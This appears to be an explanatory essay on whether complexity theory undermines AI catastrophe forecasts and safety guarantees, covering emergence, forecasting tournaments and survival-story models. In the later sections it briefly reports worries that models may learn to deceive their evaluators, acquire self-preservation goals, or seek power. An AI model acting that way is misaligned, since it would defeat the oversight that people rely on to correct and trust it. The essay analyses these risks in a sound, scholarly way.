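# Does the unpredictability of complex systems undercut AI risk forecasts or AI safety guarantees?

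## The objection and the ideas behind it

The complex systems objection holds that nobody can reason reliably from general premises to conclusions about how advanced AI systems will behave. Physicists, biologists and economists have often found that when a great many parts interact, even someone who knows every part well may be unable to work out what the whole will do. The objection extends this finding to AI because today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of interacting numbers adjusted by an automatic training process.

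Some critics use the unpredictability of complex systems to argue against risk forecasts, which are claims, usually probabilities, that AI will cause some broad kind of harm. Others use it to argue against safety guarantees, which are claims that a system will not behave in a specified harmful way under any of the stated conditions. The same argument can also be used against both. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI systems, their training and their surroundings as complex systems, and conclude that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. Regulators would then face deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on, or justify, probabilities for the outcomes.

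### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the objection runs:

1. Advanced AI is a complex system.
2. Complex systems show emergent behaviour, which appears in the whole and not in any part taken singly.
3. Nobody can predict emergent behaviour by decomposition, that is, by analysing the parts and combining the results.
4. First-principles claims about advanced AI depend on decomposition.
5. Therefore nobody should trust first-principles claims about what advanced AI will do.
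   - 5a, about forecasts: first-principles arguments that AI will probably cause a catastrophe fail, and so do first-principles arguments that it probably will not.
   - 5b, about guarantees: first-principles arguments that a system will never do some harmful thing fail.

First-principles reasoning here means deriving conclusions about future AI from general premises about goals, intelligence or optimisation, with little direct observation. In the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguished two approaches to thinking about the risks of machine learning, "Engineering" and "Philosophy". First-principles reasoning belongs to the Philosophy approach.

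The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which a critic can doubt. For example, one can argue that a system with almost any ambitious goal will find money and computing power useful. This argument starts from the goal, which is a property of the whole system, and doesn't refer to any component. A defender of the objection can reply that somebody still has to connect the goal to the machinery that produces the behaviour, and that this is where surprises arise.

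Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because "advanced AI" may mean a single trained network or the network together with everything around it. Kolt and colleagues mean both. One of their examples is software that predicts house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, which changes prices, and the new prices feed into the next predictions. Inspecting the software alone would not reveal this feedback loop.

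Landgrebe and Smith make a related but stronger argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer, and that AI equal to human intelligence is therefore impossible. People who raise the complex systems objection can grant that very capable AI will exist and dispute only what anyone can know about it beforehand.

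### What makes a system complex

Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from Herbert Simon, who worked on both human organisations and early AI programs. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described such a system as having "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, he wrote, "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole".

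"Not trivial" is much weaker than "impossible". Simon meant the gap between part and whole as a practical difficulty, and thought that a person could consistently be a reductionist in principle and a holist in daily work. So premise 3 does not follow from the definition, because a system can be complex in Simon's sense and still be understood through patient analysis.

Much of Simon's paper explains why patient analysis succeeds so often. Simon attributes this success to near-decomposability, which means that interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them. He gives the example of a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Fairly good insulation separates its rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, a few hours later the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms.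 After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature.

If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, and all cubicles have the same heat capacity, then dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ), where rᵢⱼ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles i and j. When the coefficients rᵢⱼ are written as a table with the cubicles grouped by room, the large entries all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through aggregates in the long run. In the building, this means that one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

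Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems have this property, but argued that it is common in nature and used a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and both are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds each watch in a single run, and it falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes roughly four thousand times as long per watch. On this account, evolution favours systems built from stable pieces because they form much faster.

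The parable concerns which systems tend to exist, so it allows for exceptions. Simon warned that important systems that are complex but lack this layered structure may to a considerable extent escape human understanding, because an analyst would have to follow every elementary interaction. Later theorists have given such systems more weight. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, faults Simon for still holding to near-decomposability in 1996 and leaving out the theory of complex adaptive systems.

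### Emergence, weak and strong

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or patterns that its parts do not have on their own. Its best-known slogan, "more is different", comes from the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Ganguli (2026), who applies Anderson's idea to the study of intelligence, gives the example of water, whose wetness comes from the interaction of many H₂O molecules.

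Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and denied only that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, for about thirty years before anyone explained it. They also needed new concepts suited to the larger scale.

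Philosophers distinguish two kinds of emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected, given the lower-level principles. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He lists "connectionist networks", an earlier generation of neural networks, among the cases where the high-level behaviour is deducible, perhaps with great difficulty. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also distinguishes a weak form, which fits a purely physical picture of the world, from a strong form, which does not.

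Weak emergence is the kind relevant to the objection. A neural network is a program running on a computer, and an engineer with a copy can compute its output for any input. The question is whether there is a quicker way to learn what it will do. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a stricter definition of the term that helps with this question. Under that definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

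Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some starting patterns are easy to follow. A square of four living cells never changes, and a five-cell pattern called the glider moves diagonally across the grid forever. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads outwards, producing debris and gliders. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow without limit was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

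Bedau took "only by simulation" to be a fact about the system that would hold even for a calculator of unlimited speed. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts the reply from some philosophers, including Wilson, that the definition can only describe the state of human knowledge. The dispute matters for premise 3 because better theory might remove the barrier if it lies in what people happen to know, but no future science will remove it if it lies in the system.

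### Chaos and computational irreducibility

One source of the difficulty is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who knows the exact law of motion but has slightly imprecise measurements eventually can't predict the system's state. A standard example is the rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. An error in the starting value doubles, on average, at every step, so an error of one part in ten billion makes the prediction useless after about 33 steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

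Chaos does not fully explain why complex systems are unpredictable. The Game of Life has no measurement error, because each cell is exactly alive or dead, yet we still have to run the R pentomino to find out how it develops. Bedau therefore treats chaos as only one source of weak emergence.

Computational irreducibility can limit prediction even when the data are perfect. A process is computationally irreducible when there is no faster way to find its later state than to run it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems are irreducible. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) sought to define the idea precisely. They used rows of black and white cells, where a rule sets each cell's next colour from the present colours of that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Starting from a single black cell, a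 simulation of the more elaborate rules needs on the order of n² cell updates to reach row n. Under rule 158, however, the rows follow a regular pattern, so a short program can write out row n directly in time proportional to n. No such shortcut is apparent for rules 30 and 110.

Zwirn and Delahaye formally define what it means for a process to have no shortcut. Let Eₙ be the state after n steps, and T(n) the time the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach it. The process is irreducible if every program that computes Eₙ for all n must produce intermediate results from which a fixed second program can quickly recover E₁, E₂ and so on. "Quickly" means that, as n grows, the time needed to recover state n becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step. Any method of getting the answer therefore follows nearly the same path as the process itself. They prove that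 for such a process no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor.

They could not prove that any particular process meets the definition, and left that as an open problem with rules 30 and 110 as candidates. The claim that some AI system is computationally irreducible is therefore a conjecture, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. The theorem also concerns the exact state Eₙ, down to every cell, while people often want to know something much less detailed.

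### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a few summary quantities. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can follow them all, but for most purposes a few quantities are enough. For a dilute gas, pressure P, volume V, temperature T and the number of molecules N obey PV = NkT, where k is a constant of nature. Heating a sealed canister therefore raises the pressure by a calculable amount, wherever the individual molecules are. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats a compressed description of this kind, which can still predict the system's behaviour, as the minimum requirement for emergence.

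The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in the online notebook *Emergent Properties* that the pressure and temperature of a gas are emergent in the plainest sense, since no single molecule has them, yet physicists can explain them entirely from the molecules and predict them well in advance. So if "emergent" means only "absent from the parts taken singly", premise 3 is false. Someone who wants to keep the premise must use a stricter sense, such as Bedau's, and give some evidence that the behaviour of AI systems is emergent in that sense.

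### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

"Unpredictable" is ambiguous in the same way. Shalizi notes that "predict" can mean to foresee an event or to deduce it from something else. For arguments about AI, it helps to distinguish four claims.

A behaviour may simply be one that nobody predicted, even though someone could have. For example, a driver may be surprised by a closed road because they didn't read the notice the council published weeks earlier.

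People can sometimes predict a system's behaviour even when it is impossible to derive from the parts. Nobody could work out what a banknote can buy by studying its paper and ink, because that depends on what people will accept. Yet shoppers who expect it to buy a loaf of bread tomorrow are nearly always right.

Sometimes only the details of a system are unpredictable. A cook heating a pan of popcorn cannot predict which kernel will pop first, but can predict with confidence that most will pop within a few minutes.

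The last and strongest claim is that nobody can predict anything about the matter. This is rarely true in everyday life. An unmarked parcel from an unknown sender comes close, but we still know that its contents fit inside the box.

Different claims about unpredictability need different evidence. Past surprises support the claim that people failed to predict something, and chaos supports the claim that details can't be predicted far ahead. Neither establishes that nothing can be known. An argument equivocates if its evidence concerns one meaning of "unpredictable" and its conclusion concerns another.

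### The shape of a forecast and of a guarantee

A risk forecast has the form P(A) = p, or P(A) ≥ p, where A is a broad class of outcomes. For example, a forecaster might claim that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill at least a million people before 2060. An engineered pandemic, a war started by automated weapons, or a long failure of power grids would each make A true. The forecaster doesn't have to say which of these will happen, but she has to defend the number. Since one outcome can hardly refute a claim of 10 per cent, she needs grounds other than the outcome.

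A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not do anything in a set of behaviours B under any condition in a set C. For example, someone might claim that a chatbot will never give working instructions for a nerve agent, whatever the user types. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but the person who makes it chooses B and C and can keep them narrow.

A safety assurance is any reasoned claim that a system is safe enough, whether it rests on test results, a proof, or something in between. A guarantee is the strictest kind of assurance, and many safety claims are looser. When a developer states that the chance of a serious failure is below one in a million, the assurance has the form P(A) ≤ p, where A is the failure and p is one in a million, and it is logically a forecast.

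People can make both kinds of claim about the Game of Life. Bedau observes that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise, because people can build a general-purpose computer inside the game and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computation will halt. But by running enough random starting patterns, anyone can estimate the probability that a glider will soon appear. And for some patterns, such as the unchanging square, it is easy to prove that no glider will ever appear.

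The game has fixed rules and an experimenter can run it repeatedly, but nobody can repeat the arrival of advanced AI to count how often it ends in catastrophe, or list in advance every condition a deployed system will meet. Does the unpredictability of complex systems have to undermine forecasts and guarantees equally, or can one remain reliable when the other doesn't?

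## The case that complexity undermines forecasts of AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has good grounds for putting a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. They object to governments acting on these forecasts, but not to people making them as an academic exercise or to guide private decisions. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and it can't do that with a number the forecaster can't explain.

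Their argument relies on the observation that the risk depends on technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model the way physicists model a falling rock. The argument doesn't need a theorem about complex systems.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability: induction, deduction and the forecaster's own judgement.

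An inductive forecast estimates risk from a reference class of similar past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. The choice of class might shift the insurer's estimate by 20% or so, and it matters much more in geopolitics. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

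Deduction starts from a theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable evidence. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less well supported than the physics of impacts, and it is irrelevant to whether people would keep control.

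That leaves judgement, and here the best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median estimates for AI:

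| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The forecasts vary much more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say these figures differ by a factor of 100 or more. That comparison exaggerates the disagreement between the groups, because it takes high estimates from the more worried group and low estimates from the less worried one. The medians differ about eightfold, but even that gap is a problem for a policymaker who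 wants to know what the risk is.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain most of the gap between them either. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median among those who answered rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts, so the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

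The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 panel survey about a catastrophe on the scale of the table's lower half. The median expert put the chance of one caused by AI before 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The difference from the 2022 figures isn't evidence of a trend, because the panel and the conditions both changed.

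### Whether track records can help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained probabilities for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports a probability below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F scores better.

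Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. F and G differ only on a fraction ε of events. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and of order ε² under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Averaged over all events, the advantages are of order ε² and ε³. Single scores vary far more by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a variance of about 0.1/N. Telling F from G therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (about a hundred million) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (about a trillion) with the Brier score.

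Those enormous numbers apply when F and G answer different questions, so their luck doesn't cancel out. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A habit of exaggerating rare risks can therefore be detected when there are many rare risks to forecast. This helps little with AI, because nobody can pose a thousand separate questions about human extinction and wait for the answers, and a forecaster with a good record on coups or floods may have no special insight into superintelligence.

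The scoring also gives forecasters who are unsure of a rare risk a reason to lean high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who overstates a rare risk receives almost no penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect a bias in who makes the forecasts, since a belief that AI will change the world is one reason people become AI researchers. They grant that there are reasons to expect underestimates too, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI.

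### The case for putting numbers on it anyway

People who defend numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a number is clearer than a phrase like "very unlikely", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast, though it has no number, and if the evidence is too weak to support "10%", it is hard to see how the same evidence supports "probably increase".

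Stating beliefs as numbers also makes inconsistencies easier to spot. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-driven cyberattack will shut down a national power grid at 1%. The overall risk must be at least the chance of the attack times the risk given the attack, so their estimate after such an attack can't exceed one in ten thousand. If they would be much more worried than that, one in a million doesn't reflect what they actually believe.

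Defenders add that changes in an estimate over time are useful. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters had made sense of a confusing situation with no obvious reference class. But that question resolved within weeks, and invasions have happened many times before. An extinction forecast for 2100 can't be checked this way while it is still useful. Forecasting nearer events that would precede a catastrophe is more promising, and the two sides are close on this, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasts of AI milestones can be worth having.

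### Long chains of argument

Some critics draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume to question the reasoning behind the forecasts rather than the numbers. Hume held that we learn what causes what from experience, not from abstract reasoning alone. "A sufficiently intelligent machine would destroy humanity" is a claim about cause and effect, so on this view nobody can establish it just by reasoning about intelligence, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligent machine. Hume's historical writing gives a second reason for doubt. Societies develop through so many interacting circumstances that a blacksmith in 1450 could not have foreseen the semiconductor. The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to a similar radical uncertainty about AI. In the essay "Of Commerce", Hume advised against linking too many consequences together, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

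The arithmetic bears Hume out. If a catastrophe requires n steps, and step i has probability pᵢ given that all the earlier ones have happened, then

P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a forecast depends on six steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Lowering each step to 65% reduces the result to about 7.5%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim about future AI is nearer 80% or 65%, yet that difference changes the forecast by a factor of about three and a half.

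A well-known real example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Hadshar lists its first four steps, which run up to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that it would become possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced AI systems, and 80% that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them. Carlsmith then gave 40% that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and 65% that some deployed systems would seek power with very damaging results. Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%, and the remaining steps lowered Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe to about 5%.

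A long chain of steps doesn't always make catastrophe unlikely, because the steps are often correlated. Suppose that alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of six steps has a probability of 95% if it's hard and 65% if it's easy. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. But the chance of all six is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, or about 41%, rather than the 26% it would be if the steps were independent. A chain also describes only one route to disaster, and any other route adds to the total risk.

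Hume's advice also applies to confident optimists. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% but admits a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 5% has contradicted themselves, because that chance alone makes the overall risk at least 0.5%. Greater uncertainty moves both very high and very low estimates towards the middle.

### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying us. Doom, which they define to include near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy, happens only if all four fail. They calculate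 its probability by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the previous ones have failed.

This is the same formula as before with different factors, and it is just as sensitive to them. A forecaster who gives each way of surviving a 10% chance gets a 66% risk of doom. The risk falls to 6.25% at 50% each, and to 0.01% at 90% each. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each way of surviving therefore changes the risk by a factor of 6,561.

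Cappelen and colleagues still think the exercise supports a risk of at least 5%. If the two routes that keep AI weak have a combined chance of 80%, the other two need a combined chance of more than 75% to keep the risk below 5%, and they doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence. The wide range of estimates doesn't support optimism either, because someone who gives equal weight to the 66% and one-in-ten-thousand estimates should put the risk at their average, about 33%.

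Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Dung's main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People survive in that world even though nobody has aligned all the systems or kept watch over them. Each omitted survival story makes the estimated probability of catastrophe too high, so the method yields an upper bound. The traditional method adds up the ways humanity could be destroyed but misses some, so it yields a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods and checking that the lower bound doesn't exceed the upper bound.

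Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point in principle and offered to add a fifth story about many AI systems. They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party. You list reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the list only after seeing many people miss parties. Those cases give us a reference class, and the lack of one for AI catastrophe is what made forecasting it difficult in the first place.

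Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the model treats each safeguard as a separate barrier, while accidents in complex systems often come from parts interacting in ways nobody expected. For example, an attempt to ban AI research might reduce funding for safety work and leave people less able to oversee the AI that somebody eventually builds anyway. Grossi also shows how much the estimate can change without any new evidence. If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight would themselves use well-aligned AI or a research ban, so they can't work once alignment and bans have failed. Allowing for this raises the risk to about 10.4%. If there are instead four further survival stories nobody has thought of, each with an even chance of success, the risk falls from 6.25% to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody can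 sensibly assign a number, or even a range, to possibilities they haven't imagined.

Other commentators dispute the model's inputs. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, contends that Cappelen and colleagues never establish that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people, since states also have conflicting goals and mostly don't annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their strength is comparable, which may not hold between humans and a superintelligence. The arithmetic can't resolve this disagreement, and changing the estimate for that one question by a few points is enough to change the final figure noticeably.

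### If human-level AI is impossible

The boldest use of complexity against risk forecasts comes from Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that complex systems make AI equal to human intelligence mathematically impossible. If they are right, the chance that such an AI destroys humanity is zero, not just hard to estimate. They restated the argument in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

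Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average across many parallel runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged across many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over time, a single player's wealth is multiplied by an average of √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, a round. So nearly everybody loses about 5% a round and drifts towards ruin, while a few lucky players win enough to keep the average rising.

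Machine learning researchers estimate a system's future performance from its performance on a sample of past data. This works if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations unlike any on record, so no sample of human behaviour can be adequate. They define intelligence as the ability to respond well to such novelty without preparation. They argue that a human brain can do this but a computer can't, because it would need a mathematical model that nobody can obtain.

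The premises don't support that conclusion. When the distribution shifts, good results in training no longer guarantee good results later, but the system won't necessarily fail. Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a gamble is non-ergodic, yet a simple calculation is enough to predict that nearly every player will end up poor. They answer that real complex systems lack the regularity of this toy example. That may be true of some, but they would have to show it for the particular tasks that human-level AI would perform.

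A common reply is that people can build things they can't model. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a blog post on Landgrebe and Smith's book, gives the internet and the global economy as examples. Neural networks are another, since they gain abilities in training that nobody could have written down. A reader's comment under the post defends Landgrebe and Smith, saying they object because training needs representative data and none exists for general human intelligence, not because engineers fail to understand what they build. If so, the dispute is about whether a system trained on the past can handle what is new, which can be tested.

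Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, used conversation as their test. They argued that nobody could ever train a machine to converse convincingly on open-ended subjects, because no mathematical model fits human dialogue, no quantity of data covers its variety, and much of what speakers mean goes unsaid. In 2019 they could point to the limitations of Siri and Alexa, but chatbots now hold long, fluent conversations about almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call such achievements partial emulations, in the way that a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. That may be right, but a machine doesn't need to replicate a human mind to outperform one, and partial emulations can already do much of what Landgrebe and Smith had declared out of reach.

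Their newer prediction is that machines will fail on sequences of text that are not in their training data. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. Proofs that nobody had found can't have been in the training data, so the prediction, taken literally, is false.

Landgrebe and Smith distrust most evidence of this sort because test questions leak into training data. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had serious flaws. The leak is a fair criticism of that test, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith also concede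 that flaws in a test don't show that there is nothing for it to measure.

It is also odd to use the unpredictability of complex systems to argue that something will never happen. That argument is itself purely first-principles reasoning, so a critic who distrusts such reasoning when it leads to a prediction of catastrophe should distrust it here too.

Many AI risk forecasts don't depend on human-level AI, so even a sound proof that it is impossible would not refute them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes, and neither requires human-level AI.

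An anonymous reviewer of the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, writing for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), was not convinced that AI is impossible, noting that people build complex systems they don't understand all the time. But the reviewer thought complexity might rule out a formal guarantee that such a system is safe.

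## The case that complexity undermines assurances of AI safety

People who worry about AI often accept that complex systems are unpredictable, and conclude that nobody can promise advanced AI will be safe. Jacob Steinhardt made this case in 2023, arguing that ordinary engineering methods won't be enough to make neural networks safe because these networks are complex adaptive systems. The many parts of such systems interact, adjust to their surroundings and change together over time. Other examples are firms, ecosystems, financial markets and the human brain.

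### How attempts at control backfire

Steinhardt blames emergence, which often keeps an engineer from tracing a failure to one faulty part, and feedback loops, through which an intervention in one place changes how other parts behave. Those changes can cancel the intervention or make matters worse.

One of his examples is a city that builds roads to relieve congestion, attracts new drivers and ends up with worse congestion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the drive to work takes 20 minutes on an empty road, plus 10 minutes for every thousand cars per lane, while the train takes 40 minutes. Commuters switch to driving as long as it is quicker, so traffic grows to 2,000 cars per lane, at which point driving also takes 40 minutes. Then the city doubles the number of lanes. The drive falls to 30 minutes, and train passengers switch to driving until it takes 40 minutes again. If the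 railway responds to its losses by running fewer trains, and the train journey rises to 45 minutes, the drive will rise to 45 minutes as well, leaving everyone with a longer journey than before the city added lanes.

Steinhardt fears a similar effect in AI training. He compares it to a low dose of antibiotics, which leaves some bacteria alive that can then evolve resistance. If developers first train a model with error-prone human evaluators, the model may learn small tricks that fool them, and then improve those tricks as the evaluators get better. He recommends high-quality oversight from the start, so that successful deception would require a large jump in behaviour.

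Steinhardt adds that complex adaptive systems often act as though they had goals of their own. An ant colony finds food and defends itself although each ant follows simple rules, and an organisation often pursues something other than its official mission. He says two of the most common emergent goals are self-preservation and growth, as in a bureaucracy. He worries that neural networks could acquire similar goals.

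### Why standard engineering is not enough

Engineers usually rely on reliable parts, modular designs and backups, but Steinhardt doubts that these will make complex AI systems safe. Testing may not make a system reliable, since a government can test a public message on many audiences and still provoke a counterculture. Modular designs can also break down, as in the United States, where each branch of government has found ways to extend its power over time. Backups help in a machine, but a neural network often learns several copies of the same function, which makes it harder for researchers to work out what causes a behaviour.

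The argument about modularity is the weakest of these. A critic pointed out that Steinhardt doesn't ask how much worse American government would have been without the separation of powers. Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are made of fairly independent subsystems, so a system can be both modular and complex.

Steinhardt suggests refusing to build some systems, training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and deploying a variety of models that can check one another. He doesn't conclude that control is impossible, but none of these measures would guarantee safety, and he doesn't claim they would.

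### Puzzles and wicked problems

Dan Hendrycks was an early advocate of this view as a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab. His textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) distinguishes "wicked problems", which lack clear solutions, from puzzles and ordinary problems. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a page of review questions on the book's website, gives examples. Drawing up a school timetable is a puzzle, because the school has all the information it needs. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, because every remedy may have side effects and nobody can say when the work is finished. For example, when a university campus banned single-use water bottles, people bought more sugary drinks because they often forgot their reusable bottles.

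Hendrycks considers AI safety a wicked problem that will need continuing work. Medical researchers run clinical trials because they can't foresee every side effect of a drug from theory, and he expects AI developers to need trial and error too. Good results on a small model don't show that a larger one will be safe, because new behaviours can appear as models grow. He still recommends making small systems safe and scaling them up cautiously, which he thinks is more likely to work than building a large system from scratch. This approach can support safety assurances based on experience, but these are weaker than guarantees.

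### Is the comparison fair?

Critics object that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly true by definition, since people tend to call systems complex when they find them hard to understand. This is a greater problem for Hendrycks than for Steinhardt. Hendrycks defines complex systems by emergent features that nobody can, in practice, derive from the isolated parts. He grants that complexity may lie in our understanding, and says that superconductivity became "simple" once physicists explained it through pairs of electrons. On this definition, calling a neural network complex only means that people don't yet understand it through its parts. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) replies to such doubts by arguing that researchers have shown some understanding is possible, but concedes that the amount needed for safety may be out of reach.

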